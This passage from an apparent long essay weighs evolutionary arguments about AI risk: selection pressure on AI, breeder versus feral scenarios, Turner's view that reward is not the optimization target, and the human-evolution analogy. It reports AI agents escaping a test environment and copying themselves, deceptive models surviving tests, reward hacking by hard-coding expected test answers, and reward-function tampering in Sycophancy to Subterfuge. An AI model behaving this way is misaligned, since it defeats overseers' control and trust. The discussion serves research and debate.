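Hendrycks had anticipated the distinction and rejected it. He argued that developers choose under pressure from competitors, so their choices reflect what wins in the market more than what they would like. He would count nearly all commercial AI development as natural selection. Boudry and Friederich answer that what to call this process is a matter of words, but which traits it will produce is a substantive question. They are right about the theory, because neither Lewontin's conditions nor Price's equation determines which traits leave more descendants, and wild animals are a poor guide to a population with different selectors.

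The third premise is therefore decisive, and it concerns conditions rather than theory. Hendrycks compares two AI agents, one that will never break the law and one that will avoid getting caught breaking it. The second has more options, so it will sometimes earn more for its owner, and the owner's rivals will copy it. He also notes that Deep Blue followed rules engineers could inspect, while the systems that replaced it perform better and are much harder to understand.

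Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power became safer over decades of commercial or national competition. Airlines lose customers after a crash, and the costs of the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to the bankruptcy of Pan Am. Plane crashes are public, but a customer may never learn that an AI system misled her, and Hendrycks lists merely seeming useful among the traits that would help a system spread. So the airline example supports domestication only for failures that buyers or regulators can see. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has many more uses and engineers understand its workings less well, but they deny that this makes selfishness likely. Plant breeders also didn't know how their crops functioned, and their breeding produced some poisonous potatoes but didn't make crops seek dominance.

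Price's transmission term also bears on the third premise, though neither side uses it this way. Suppose a model spreads partly because it flatters its users. Selection then raises the average level of flattery. If the developer trains the flattery out before releasing the successor, transmission lowers it again, as in the population where one descendant in three reverted. One of the conditions that Hendrycks's appendix takes from Godfrey-Smith is inheritance without a built-in bias of this kind. Mutation rarely reverses a useful trait in a whole generation of wild animals, but AI developers can do that on purpose if they notice the trait and want to remove it.

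### Breeders, ecosystems and escape

*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, April 2026) distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and human control weakens. The breeder scenario corresponds to what Boudry and Friederich call domestication.

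Around 1990, the ecologist Thomas Ray built an artificial world called Tierra. He wrote a short program that copied itself with occasional errors, and let the copies compete for a computer's memory and processing time. Some descendants lost the instructions for copying and used those of their neighbors instead. These parasites spread because they were shorter and took less time to copy. Other programs then evolved defenses, and some of them exploited the parasites in turn. None of the programs had intentions, and Ray had not rewarded cheating. Tierra is good evidence that selection can produce selfish replicators without genes, and a reason to take the theory seriously outside biology. It is weaker evidence about systems that people sell, test and withdraw, because survival in Tierra depended on the programs' own copying.

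Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems would become dangerous if they competed for many generations without human control. They call this going feral, as domesticated animals do when they live and breed on their own. So they and Müller and colleagues largely share a theory, and disagree mostly about how near today's systems are to meeting its conditions.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is an experimental system that keeps an archive of coding programs, uses a language model to rewrite one of them, and tests the new version. Müller and colleagues think such techniques bring AI closer to an ecosystem scenario. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replied that people chose the two sets of coding problems that mostly determine which programs leave descendants. He is right about this system, though he would have to reconsider if its programs began to choose their own tests.

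Müller and colleagues and Boudry also disagree about models that anyone can download. Developers may breed for docility, but later users can select for attention, for getting past filters or for skill at hacking. Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry compares it with medieval farmers, who produced many breeds without a central plan. Many independent choices can still add up to a result that none of the choosers wanted, as Boudry and Friederich had conceded about markets. Whether to call that breeding is a question of words. Predicting the result requires knowing whether the versions that spread most are also the hardest to control.

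Müller and colleagues have a theoretical reason to worry. According to HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, farmers selected for traits such as milk yield that don't affect whether people can control the animals. Developers select for intelligence, which may help a system get around its controls. The theory allows this, because selection for one trait also shifts any other heritable trait correlated with it. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster and no harder to control. But a chess program only chooses moves on a board, so it has little opportunity to evade control. Evidence about programs that write code and use the internet would be more relevant.

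Boudry claims that companies select against bad behavior, while Müller and colleagues warn that imperfect control selects for whatever evades it. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 versions of a model, 100 of them deceptive, and discards the 90 deceptive versions that the tests detect. The deceptive share drops from 10% to about 1%, which fits Boudry's claim, but every deceptive version that remains is one the tests missed, which is what Müller and colleagues fear. One round of testing doesn't make these hidden versions multiply. They would also have to leave more copies than the honest versions, or new hidden versions would have to keep appearing faster than developers removed them. Boudry and Friederich say that nobody has given a compelling reason to expect such a gradual buildup.

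In July 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They said that evolution had not caused this behavior, but that the behavior could open the way to an ecosystem scenario. They also invoked the precautionary principle, under which a lack of certainty is no excuse for delaying protection against serious and irreversible harm. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, objected that the principle ignores what is lost by forgoing a technology, and gave nuclear power as an example. This disagreement is about policy, and better evolutionary theory wouldn't settle it. Boudry does support a ban on releasing AI agents that copy themselves.

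A commenter on Boudry's essay pointed to an incident that same month, in which agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The incident is serious evidence that agents can escape human control, but it would be evidence of natural selection only if it also involved copies that inherited differences and spread at different rates because of them.

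The two sides also disagree about what would happen after an escape. Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, because parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. But a parasite that kills every host dies out too, whereas AI systems would depend on people in this way only as long as people ran the power stations and repaired the computers. A system competing with people for electricity might be closer to a rival species than to a parasite. Boudry mentions that humans drove several large mammals to extinction, but treats this as an exception that happened because a uniquely intelligent species faced unintelligent ones. He expects domesticated AI systems to help hunt down the feral ones, so his reassurance depends on which side has the more capable systems.

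Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, proposed a way to check the conditions before an escape. They would assess five properties of a deployed system:

- whether it can create new copies or instances of itself;
- whether its instructions, memories, tools or code persist in later versions;
- whether it can vary them, for instance by rewriting itself;
- whether rewards, tests or sales favor some versions over others;
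- whether it can reach outside resources such as browsers and rented computers.

Developers would also keep records of which version descended from which, as breeders do. Boudry cares most about whether a system can reproduce by itself, because one that cannot remains domesticated. Rana and Singh give no numerical cutoffs, but they propose some outright limits, including a ban on systems acquiring computing power or deploying themselves without supervision.

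## Purpose in talk of evolution and training

People say that evolution "wants" animals to reproduce and that training "wants" a high score. Such a phrase can mean that the process has a goal, that its products have that goal, or only that some part of a product has a function. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for the others. A rabbit's long hind legs function to carry it away from foxes, but legs have no goals. The rabbit may have the goal of reaching its burrow, but presumably no rabbit has ever had the goal of leaving many descendants, and the process that lengthened its legs had no goal at all.

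### Functions and goals

Under the selected-effect theory, the standard account of function in the philosophy of biology, a trait's function is the effect that made selection favor it. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Ancestors whose hearts pumped well left more descendants, while the noise made no difference, so pumping is the function and the noise is a by-product. Because the theory refers only to history, a biologist can say what a trait is for without supposing that anybody intended it.

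Goals are harder to define. The biologist Colin Pittendrigh introduced the word "teleonomy" in 1958. According to Samir Okasha's *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022), the word distinguished the goal-directed behavior of organisms from the discredited idea that evolution follows a plan. Ernst Mayr later defined a teleonomic process as one that follows a program, mostly a genetic one built by natural selection, and stops at an endpoint. For example, a salmon swims until it reaches the stream where it hatched. The program exists before the salmon sets out, so there is no need to suppose that the arrival causes the journey. Mayr rejected an older definition of purpose as correction by feedback, which Norbert Wiener and two colleagues had proposed in 1943. He thought feedback only made teleonomic processes more precise.

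A behavior's goal can differ from its function. Freshwater plankton move up and down over the day, and the philosopher Larry Wright argued in 1973 that their goal is to keep the light around them roughly constant. An experimenter can test this with lamps. The function is something correlated with light, which Okasha thinks is probably avoiding predators. Under a bright lamp in a tank with no predators, the plankton would presumably still sink.

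Okasha doubts that goal-directed processes form a natural kind. A tadpole becomes a frog, an injured salamander regrows its leg and a salmon finds its stream, all despite disturbances, but learning how one of them does this tells a biologist nothing about the others. Grouping processes by behavior alone also makes it hard to exclude a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl. Mayr's genetic program would have given the group a common cause, but genes respond too much to their surroundings to work as a fixed set of instructions. Okasha thinks the best remaining candidate for a common cause is an inner state that represents the endpoint and helps bring it about, which is close to what Hubinger and colleagues require of an optimizer. If no such state is found in the right cases, he would conclude that people project goals onto these processes.

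### Organisms as agents, selection as an agent

Biologists still write as though animals planned their reproduction. For example, they say female rats kill malformed pups because the rats know the pups won't survive and don't want to waste resources on them. In his 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Okasha defends this way of thinking only if the organism's traits evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal, the organism's own fitness (its success in leaving descendants). He calls this condition unity of purpose.

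Organisms sometimes lack unity of purpose. Some male fruit flies carry an X chromosome with genes that destroy the sperm carrying a Y. Those genes spread because all the surviving sperm carry the X, even though the fly ends up with far fewer sperm. An ant infected with a liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. The fluke needs this to complete its life cycle. A biologist could not explain either case by asking what the fly or the ant was trying to achieve. Organisms mostly suppress such conflicts, though, so Okasha thinks treating them as agents captures a real pattern that a list of separate functions would miss.

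The biologist Andy Gardner (2019) defends the practice as an aid to reasoning. People solve logical problems much more easily when the problems involve agents with goals, so biologists who think in these terms are more likely to anticipate effects they would overlook if they tracked only gene frequencies. Robert Wilson, reviewing *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, is less sure that Okasha's unity condition can settle what counts as an agent, because unity comes in degrees. Some plants carry genes that make them male-sterile, and one could say that the plant isn't an agent in this respect, or just as easily that it has decided to put up with them.

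Okasha is much more critical of treating selection itself as the agent, as in talk of "mother nature" choosing the best traits. He thinks such talk often goes too far and causes confusion. Selection has no single body whose traits all serve one end. Yudkowsky's *An Alien God* (2007) points out that foxes seem well designed to catch rabbits, and rabbits to escape foxes. A single designer of both would be working against itself, and Yudkowsky says there are as many "evolutions" as there are breeding populations. Selection also has no foresight. In the human eye, the nerves run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave a blind spot where they exit. No single mutation could turn the whole retina around, and a half-turned one would cause blindness.

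Veit (2021), in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, agrees that treating selection as an agent probably does more harm than good, though he notes that Hannah Rubin defends the practice. It appeals partly because selection seems to have an obvious aim, maximizing fitness.

### Does selection maximize fitness?

Textbooks on animal behavior often state that natural selection maximizes fitness, but most population geneticists, who calculate how gene frequencies change, doubt it. Jonathan Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, separates several claims that people confuse. Two of them are that selection keeps increasing a population's average fitness, and that a population settles only where its average fitness is at a maximum. Both are true in simple models with one gene whose effects don't depend on how common it is. But in 1964 P. A. P. Moran built a model with two genes in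 which average fitness falls.

A prisoner's dilemma shows more simply how selection can lower the average. Each individual meets a random partner and either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators leave 3 descendants each, and two defectors leave 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector leaves 5 and the cooperator none. Offspring behave like their parent. If p is the share of cooperators,

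cooperators leave 3p on average

defectors leave 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p

Defectors' payoff is higher than cooperators' by 1 + p, which is positive for every p, so selection always favors them. The population's average payoff is 1 + 3p − p², which falls whenever p falls.

| Generation | Cooperators | Average number of descendants |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 2.89 |
| 1 | 84% | 2.82 |
| 3 | 63% | 2.50 |
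| 5 | 31% | 1.84 |
| 8 | 0.7% | 1.02 |

Nothing except selection is acting on this population, and it ends up with about a third of its original average.

On a newer reading, R. A. Fisher's "fundamental theorem of natural selection" (1930) is exactly true but covers only part of the change in average fitness, so it doesn't prove, as it may seem to, that selection can't lower average fitness. At the start, cooperators leave 2.7 descendants each and defectors 4.6. If those numbers stayed fixed, the growing share of defectors would raise the average from 2.89 to 3.00 in one generation. But everyone now meets more defectors, and the average drops to 2.82. The theorem covers the rise to 3.00 but not the effect of meeting more defectors.

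The biologist Alan Grafen made the claim about individuals instead. His Formal Darwinism project starts from the Price equation and links changes in gene frequency to the mathematics of an agent choosing the best available strategy. The prisoner's dilemma is consistent with this kind of claim. Once everybody defects, a cooperator would leave no descendants instead of one, so each individual is doing the best it can given what the others do.

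Sickle-cell anemia is a harder case for the claim about individuals. One copy of the gene protects people against malaria, but two copies cause a serious disease, and parents with one copy each can have children with none, one or two. So the population settles into a mixture in which many people don't have the best combination. Peter Hammerstein replies that such a state is a temporary stop, like a streetcar's, and that later mutations can move the population on. Birch concludes that Grafen's links don't establish a biologically meaningful maximization principle. He suggests looking for principles that hold under stated conditions, and then showing that those conditions held when a particular trait evolved, which is the last of the four checks.

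### Adaptations without a pursuit of fitness

Selection can bring a trait close to its best form without giving the animal fitness as a goal. John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, described organisms as "adaptation-executers" rather than fitness-maximizers. An animal carries out the behaviors that helped its ancestors reproduce, whether or not they still help. Yudkowsky's example is taste. Calories were reliably scarce for our ancestors, so genes for loving calories spread, and people still love them when they are overweight. An engineer would have made cheeseburgers delicious only to people short of fat, and lettuce delicious to anyone short of vitamins.

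Purposive language has misled professional biologists too. Tooby (2023), in *The False Allure of Group Selection*, recalls that they once explained dominance hierarchies as good for the species, since weaker animals gave up resources to stronger ones without a fight. The zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards argued that selection between groups had produced many such sacrifices. In Yudkowsky's *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* (2007) the main example is the belief that predators hold back from breeding so that they don't exhaust their prey. The trouble is that foxes that don't hold back will eat the spared rabbits and raise more cubs. Restraint can spread only if

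C/B < F

where C is what restraint costs the animal, B is what its neighbors gain and F is the average relatedness between neighbors. If a fox gives up one cub and its neighbors gain two between them, the neighbors have to be more closely related than full siblings usually are. In one simulation that Yudkowsky describes, a form of altruism that cost 3% of fitness survived alongside selfishness in groups of 25. Selfishness took over when the groups doubled to 50, or when the cost doubled to 6%.

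Predators turned out not to restrain their breeding. Michael Wade then created the extreme conditions that group selection requires in a laboratory, repeatedly selecting the insect populations with the fewest adults. In Yudkowsky's account, the adults ate eggs and larvae, especially female ones, instead of breeding less.

Wade's selection for small populations produced them by a method that no kind planner would have chosen. The phrase "for the good of the group" had led people to imagine a planner, and so to expect a planner's methods. Yudkowsky blames the biologists' sense of beauty, because they started from a picture of harmony in nature and then looked for a mechanism that would produce it. The idea of selection between groups was not itself the mistake, and biologists later revived it with better mathematics and with attention to the ways groups can enforce cooperation.

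### Do trained systems pursue reward?

In AI, the word "reward" suggests a purpose. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner challenged the assumption that a system trained on reward will come to want reward. By his test, a system is a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward.

Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led up to it, and those were probably about trash, such as one for grabbing whatever looks like trash in the middle of the camera's view. Computations about the button didn't lead to any presses, so nothing has strengthened them. Later the robot may work out that pressing the button would change its network. Turner sees no reason why it would then press the button. A robot that cares about tidying has a reason not to, because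 pressing it would make the robot care about the button and tidy less.

One objection is that training selects for systems that get a lot of reward. Turner answers that evolution selected for fitness but didn't produce animals that pursue fitness, so selecting for something doesn't guarantee a product that pursues it. This use of evolution is sound because one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. It would take many more cases to support the claim that training never produces reward optimizers. Turner adds that selecting for reward also selects for whatever always goes along with it, such as the color red in the maze where every door was red.

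Researchers have also proved that certain learning methods eventually find the behavior with the most reward, but the proofs depend on very thorough exploration. Turner points out that a real machine that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms, and *When is reward ever the optimization target* asked for proofs or experiments that would show how broad. A program that predicts the results of its actions and searches for those with the highest predicted reward is clearly pursuing predicted reward. In 2023 Turner limited his argument to methods that adjust a system's behavior directly, without such predictions. *Two notions of a goal* points out that "goal" can mean either the states a system steers toward or the measure of success that shapes its learning. After training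 stops, only the steering continues, while people keep learning as they steer.

Turner has since withdrawn part of the argument. In 2022 he asked why a robot early in training would connect trash with reward any more than with the color of the walls. But a language model processes a great deal of text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so it may already have computations about reward that training can strengthen. Much of that text describes clever AI systems as always chasing reward, and a model may reproduce the pattern. In a later essay, Turner considers direct pursuit of reward more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously.

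By 2025, language models were often finding unintended ways to score well. For example, a model asked to write a program might hard-code the answers that the tests expect. People call this "reward hacking", and some took it as proof that models pursue reward. Turner calls it specification gaming and distinguishes it from reward optimization, because a system can score well without doing the task, whatever its goal.

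Attempts to seize the reward signal itself look much rarer. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, researchers at Anthropic tried to lead a Claude model gradually toward rewriting its own reward function. By Turner's count, the model did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. That is good evidence that this model had no strong tendency to tamper, but weaker evidence about models that Anthropic and others have trained since. The result also does little to rule out that a model could leave its reward function alone and still choose its actions to get reward.

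Models sometimes mention reward in the reasoning they write before answering. This seems to be more direct evidence, but Turner thinks it is ambiguous. "To get higher reward, I should do X" might be a loose way of referring to doing well, a pattern copied from text about AI, or a step toward some other goal. Only a model that valued reward for its own sake would contradict his claim. Animal studies give another reason for caution. Portia spiders scan the terrain and take long detours to reach their prey, as if they had planned the route, but Okasha reports experiments showing that they follow a simple rule, moving according to where they see horizontal lines.

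Psychologists can test whether an animal is acting from habit or pursuing a goal. In Anthony Dickinson's test, a rat first learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food unattractive to the rat and offers the lever again. A rat that keeps pressing is acting from habit, while one that stops was pressing to get the food.

A similar test might work on a model that mentions its grader. Experimenters could convince it that the grader is switched off and see whether it still writes the expected answers into the program. If it does, the score isn't driving the behavior. If it stops, it may have been pursuing the score, or it may be responding to a hint about what the experimenters want, so the test can rule out a motive more easily than it can establish one.

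Turner has also stated what would prove his prediction wrong. Somebody would have to publish a system that, after standard training, chooses reward over the task more than 70% of the time in varied settings. The system would also have to interfere with the reward signal, for instance by altering stored values or deceiving whoever assigns the reward. This last condition makes the prediction too hard to disprove, because a system could care only about reward and still never interfere with the signal, if doing the task were the easiest way to get reward.

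### Safe abbreviations

Biologists and engineers can keep using "for" and "want". "Eyes are for seeing" is short for a claim about which ancestors left descendants and why, and that claim can be spelled out for anyone who doubts it. "The swallow wants to escape the cold" is safe if the swallow's traits mostly serve one end and nobody takes the phrase as a description of its brain. "The program wants to win" is fine for Deep Blue because it helps people predict the result (Daniel Dennett calls this way of predicting the intentional stance).

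"Training wants short answers" is harmless if it means that short answers scored higher and so became more common. From that, you can predict that the model will usually answer briefly when a user asks questions like those in its training. You can't conclude that the model prefers brevity, or that it will leave out clauses when a lawyer asks it to copy a contract. You also can't tell whether it learned to be brief by dropping repetition or by dropping warnings.

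## From evolution to gradient descent

Natural selection produced people who care about food, sex and status, and who mostly don't try to have as many descendants as possible. Many writers on AI expect trained systems to diverge from their training in a similar way. That inference would be much safer if natural selection and gradient descent were the same process in different systems, as boiling fluids and uniaxial magnets behave alike near their critical points. Several researchers have derived equations that cover both selection and gradient descent.

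### Frank's law

The most general of these equations comes from the evolutionary biologist Steven Frank. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, rewrote the Price equation, which splits the change in an average into selection and transmission, as

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

- θ is a list of numbers, such as the average traits of a population or the parameters of a neural network, and Δθ is the change in one step.
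- f, the force, is how steeply performance rises with each number.
- M, the metric, determines how far a given force moves each number.
- b, the bias, is steady change from other sources, such as offspring that differ from their parents in a consistent direction.
- ξ is random noise that averages to zero.

For a single trait, M and f come from Price's selection term, the covariance between the trait and relative fitness. This covariance equals the trait's variance, M, multiplied by f, the slope of the line that best fits relative fitness against the trait. With several traits, M becomes the matrix of their variances and covariances.

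A network trained by gradient descent has no population. Frank therefore imagines a population that bunches more and more tightly around its average, until the slope of the best-fitting line becomes the ordinary slope of the performance function at one point. The variance shrinks toward zero, so M has to come from somewhere else, which in a training algorithm is the designer.

Gradient descent uses the simplest M, a single learning rate for every parameter. Newton's method divides each slope by the curvature, which is how quickly the slope changes. Adam, which engineers often use to train neural networks, divides each slope by a running average of its recent size. Adam also tends to keep moving in the direction of recent steps. Frank counts this tendency, called momentum, as bias.

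Suppose the error is 50x² + y²/2, and x and y both start at 1. The slopes are 100 and 1. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 takes x to its best value, 0, in one step, but moves y only to 0.99. Newton's method divides the slopes by the curvatures, also 100 and 1, and takes both x and y to 0 in one step. Adam, once its running averages reflect slopes like these, moves x and y by about the same distance.

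| Process | Metric M | What determines M |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Variances and covariances of heritable traits | Mutation, earlier selection and chance |
| Gradient descent | One learning rate for all parameters | The engineer |
| Newton's method | One divided by the curvature | The shape of the error function |
| Adam | A learning rate divided by the recent size of each slope | The engineer and the history of the training run |

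Frank calls the law "not an empirical hypothesis but rather a universal mathematical structure". It can describe any change, because the bias and the noise account for whatever the force and the metric do not. No observation of an animal or a network could contradict it, so to forecast anything you have to supply particular values for M, f, b and ξ.

The law is still useful for comparing methods. Strong selection uses up the variation it acts on, because the best variants soon replace the others. The population then responds more slowly until mutation restores the variance. Search methods modeled on evolution have the same problem, and one of them, CMA-ES, is designed to keep its candidates varied so that the search can continue.

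Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, calls Frank's law "taxonomic rather than generative". Frank can label an algorithm's parts and match them with parts of natural selection. But a biologist can't learn from the labels what pattern of births and deaths would carry out the algorithm, or whether any could. Grimmer also objects that Frank adds the noise term to complete the law rather than deriving it from genetic drift, the random change that occurs because a finite number of individuals survive and reproduce.

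### One law, two predictions

In a hypothetical bird population, each extra millimeter of wing or beak length adds 0.1 to relative fitness. Half of the birds have wings 1 mm longer than average, and half 1 mm shorter. All of them have identical beaks.

Long-winged birds leave 1.1 descendants each, compared with 0.9 for short-winged birds. If offspring match their parents, 55% of the next generation is long-winged, and the average wing grows by 0.1 mm. Beaks stay the same because no bird has a longer one. An engineer who adjusted wing length and beak length by gradient descent would change both.

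| | Wing | Beak |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of relative fitness, per mm | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Variance in the population | 1 | 0 |
| Change under natural selection | 0.1 mm | 0 |
| Change under gradient descent, learning rate 1 | 0.1 mm | 0.1 mm |

Both results follow Frank's law, with the same force but different metrics. If mutation later gives beaks a variance of 0.01, selection starts to lengthen them, but only by 0.001 mm per generation. So knowing that two processes follow the law, and that the same change would improve performance in both, isn't enough to predict that the change will occur in both.

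Evolution and gradient descent also differ in where their by-products appear, which is among traits that vary together in evolution and among behaviors that depend on the same parameters in gradient descent. Suppose beak length makes no difference to fitness, but long-winged birds tend to have long beaks, with a covariance of 0.8. Selection for longer wings then lengthens beaks by 0.08 mm per generation. Gradient descent doesn't change a parameter whose slope is zero, but one parameter in a network usually affects many behaviors, so a change that improves one behavior can alter another that nobody scored.

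### Training a network by mutation

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved a narrower result that does make predictions. They compared gradient descent with a program that never calculates a slope. The program mutates a network by adding a small random number to every parameter, then measures the error again. If the error hasn't risen, it keeps the mutation. If the error has risen by ΔU, it keeps the mutation with probability e^(−βΔU) and otherwise restores the old parameters. A larger β makes it less likely to keep a mutation that raises the error.

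A case with one parameter shows why this resembles gradient descent. Suppose the error rises by 10 for each unit the parameter increases, each mutation adds or subtracts 0.01 with equal chance, and β is 1. The program always keeps a mutation that subtracts, because it lowers the error. It keeps about 90% of those that add, since each raises the error by 0.1 and e^(−0.1) is about 0.905. On average, the parameter falls by about 0.0005 per attempt. If the slope were twice as steep, the program would reject nearly twice as many of the harmful mutations and the parameter would fall nearly twice as fast, which is similar to gradient descent, where a parameter moves in proportion to the slope.

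Whitelam and colleagues proved that, as mutations become very small, the program becomes equivalent to gradient descent with added random noise. The learning rate is βσ²/2, where σ is the typical size of a mutation. A program that rejects every rise in error is equivalent to a variant of gradient descent in which step length doesn't depend on how steep the slope is.

The match is exact only in the limit of vanishingly small mutations, and the noise disappears only if you average many independent runs that start from the same parameters. To test whether the match holds approximately for mutations of ordinary size, Whitelam and colleagues trained a network with 7,489 parameters to reproduce a sine wave. When they averaged 100 runs of the mutating program, each parameter was essentially the same as the one gradient descent produced. In another experiment, with a less strict program and a smaller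 network, individual runs looked very little like the path of gradient descent, but the average of 1,000 runs followed it approximately. The match eventually fails as mutations get larger.

This result does well on the four checks. You can verify the size of the mutations and the rule for keeping them without looking at the trained network, and the theorem then predicts that averaged mutation and gradient descent will produce networks that treat new inputs alike. But the theorem covers a single mutating network, not a population. Whitelam and colleagues note that methods with communicating populations, or with mutations to a network's structure, don't reduce to simple gradient descent. Human ancestors lived in interacting populations, and because human evolution happened only once, there is no set of runs to average.

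Grimmer calls this result "scientifically inert" for biologists, because the rule for keeping mutations comes from physics rather than population genetics. His own derivation starts from an asexual population with random mutations. Each generation, a small group of similar individuals moves up the fitness slope in proportion to its variance, which acts as the learning rate, and also drifts randomly by a specific amount. Adding that amount of noise to ordinary gradient descent, or to many approximations of Newton's method, makes the algorithm a faithful simulation of such a lineage. Grimmer has to alter the momentum term of the Adam optimizer before it qualifies.

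Grimmer's assumptions exclude much of human evolution. He assumes that organisms don't mate and that their fitness doesn't depend on what others do. The second assumption fails for the cooperators and defectors in the prisoner's dilemma, and for people whenever they trade, fight or choose a partner.

He also describes a link that has helped biologists. Kucharavy and colleagues showed in 2023 that, in a suitable limit, an algorithm based on a standard model from population genetics becomes equivalent to gradient descent on random samples of data. They used this to connect "survival of the flattest" in biology with "flat minima" in machine learning. Survival of the flattest is the tendency of digital organisms with high mutation rates to settle where mutations do little harm, even if fitness is higher elsewhere. Flat minima are regions where small changes to a network's parameters hardly raise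 its error. The comparison is about how sensitive a solution is to random changes, not what an organism or a network pursues.

### What the equations leave out

Whitelam's program mutates a network's parameters, but human evolution altered genes, which do not list the connections in a brain. The human genome has about three billion letters, or roughly 750 megabytes of information, while an adult brain has something like 100 trillion connections. The genome can only specify how a brain grows and learns, and the remaining detail has to come from experience. Selection therefore influenced human behavior indirectly and through a limited amount of information, while gradient descent directly adjusts the values that determine a network's output.

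An animal also loses most of what it learned when it dies, because its young don't inherit the connections in its brain. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) therefore describes evolution as two nested processes, a slow one that changes genes and a fast one that starts over in each brain. Developers instead train a large model mostly in one long process, and the model keeps what it learns.

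Developers choose what to score, and they can test a system halfway through training and change the score. In evolution, nobody chose reproduction as a goal or checked whether animals were pursuing it. Training also provides far more feedback than evolution. An animal's whole life contributes one number to selection, its count of descendants, while training corrects a language model on every word it predicts.

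| | Evolution of humans | Training of a language model |
|---|---|---|
| What the process changes | Genes, which guide growth and learning | Parameters, which determine the output |
| Feedback | Number of descendants per lifetime | Error on each word, and later a score for each answer |
| What disappears | Most of what each person learned, apart from what culture preserves | What a model picks up during one conversation, unless someone saves it |
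| Who sets the objective | Nobody | Developers |

### The argument from human evolution

The best-known argument from evolution to the goals of AI goes as follows:

1. Natural selection and AI training are both optimization processes.
2. Selection for fitness produced humans, who pursue other things.
3. What holds of one optimization process holds of the other.
4. So trained AI systems will pursue things other than their training objective.

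Yudkowsky and Soares used human evolution in this way in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares expects AI systems to care, in strange and specific ways, about things that were merely correlated with the training signal. He compares this to human taste in food. People came to want things like ice cream, frozen but not melted, rather than whatever food they think will help them leave descendants.

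*The Standard Analogy* (Davis, 2024) sets out both sides in a dialogue. The pessimist, Doomimir, argues that human evolution is the only known case in which an outer optimization process produced a general intelligence. He admits that selection and gradient descent differ but doesn't think the differences affect the lesson. The optimist, Simplicia, had hoped for evidence about AI and complains of hearing the same analogy for fifteen years.

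#### Which human process resembles training?

Pope accepts that evolution optimized something, but he thinks the argument compares AI training with the wrong human process. He thinks training is like learning within a lifetime, when rewards and surprises change the connections in a brain, and that the genome corresponds to the code that sets up the training.

When a child eats ice cream, innate circuits respond to the sugar and fat, and the child becomes more inclined to seek it out. No gene encodes a desire for ice cream itself. On this account, people want ice cream because eating it was rewarding, and the lesson for developers is instead to avoid rewarding behavior they don't want.

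People can accept Pope's comparison and still share Soares's worry. Suppose an engineer designed the innate drives of early humans so that they would have many descendants on the savanna. She would sensibly make sweet things pleasant and exploration rewarding. If she came back 100,000 years later, she would find people drinking sugar-free soda, exploring imaginary worlds on screens and taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. AI developers are in a similar position because they write reward functions and can't write goals directly. The reward often comes from another trained model, whose judgments they can't fully inspect.

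That is a good reply to anyone who thinks that lifetime learning solves the problem. But unlike the engineer, who went away for 100,000 years, developers can stay, notice the soda and change the reward. If we accept Pope's comparison, the argument depends on how closely developers will watch their systems and how long they will be able to correct them, and human evolution is no evidence about either.

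#### Did humans diverge from what selection favored?

People use contraception, and in many countries they have too few children to replace themselves. Few dispute that humans are adaptation-executers, but people disagree about whether this counts as a failure of training.

Simplicia disputes the description of the target, pointing out that fitness can mean simply "that which got selected for". When a farmer breeds cows for milk, we would normally say that he selected for milk and got milk, not that he was "really" breeding for fitness, even though the cows that give more milk are the ones with more calves. If we describe evolution the same way, it selected people who found mates, gathered food, made allies and avoided disease, and people still pursue all of those things.

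Her description removes some of the mystery, but if the target is whatever traits spread, then every product of selection pursues its target by definition. Someone could use the same method to say that the trainers of an AI system that flatters its users were selecting for flattery all along, even though they wanted something else.

The pessimists' description also omits a difference that weakens their case. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could not favor people who wanted it, only people who wanted things they knew about, such as food and children. A large language model's training data includes a great deal of text about human values and its developers' intentions. Training could therefore directly strengthen a concern for those things, although it may strengthen something else. The lack of a concept explains well why humans did not evolve to want genetic fitness,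 so the human case is a worse precedent for systems that have the relevant concepts.

Pope also objects to treating modern behavior as a result of ancient training. The usual argument compares humans who left the savanna to an AI system that leaves the laboratory, but no individual human trained in one environment and then moved to the other. A modern person learns from birth in the modern world, so she is a new training run on new data, and it isn't surprising that she differs from an ancient hunter. After release, by contrast, an AI system usually has the same parameters it had at the end of training.

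He is right about brains, but genes did carry over from the old environment to the new one with little change. Drives that selection shaped when sugar was scarce now operate where it is cheap. The human case is therefore evidence about what happens when a fixed reward system operates in new conditions, which matters for developers who keep training a model with an old reward function. It is much weaker evidence about how a finished network will behave in conditions its training didn't include.

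#### Does what holds of one hold of the other?

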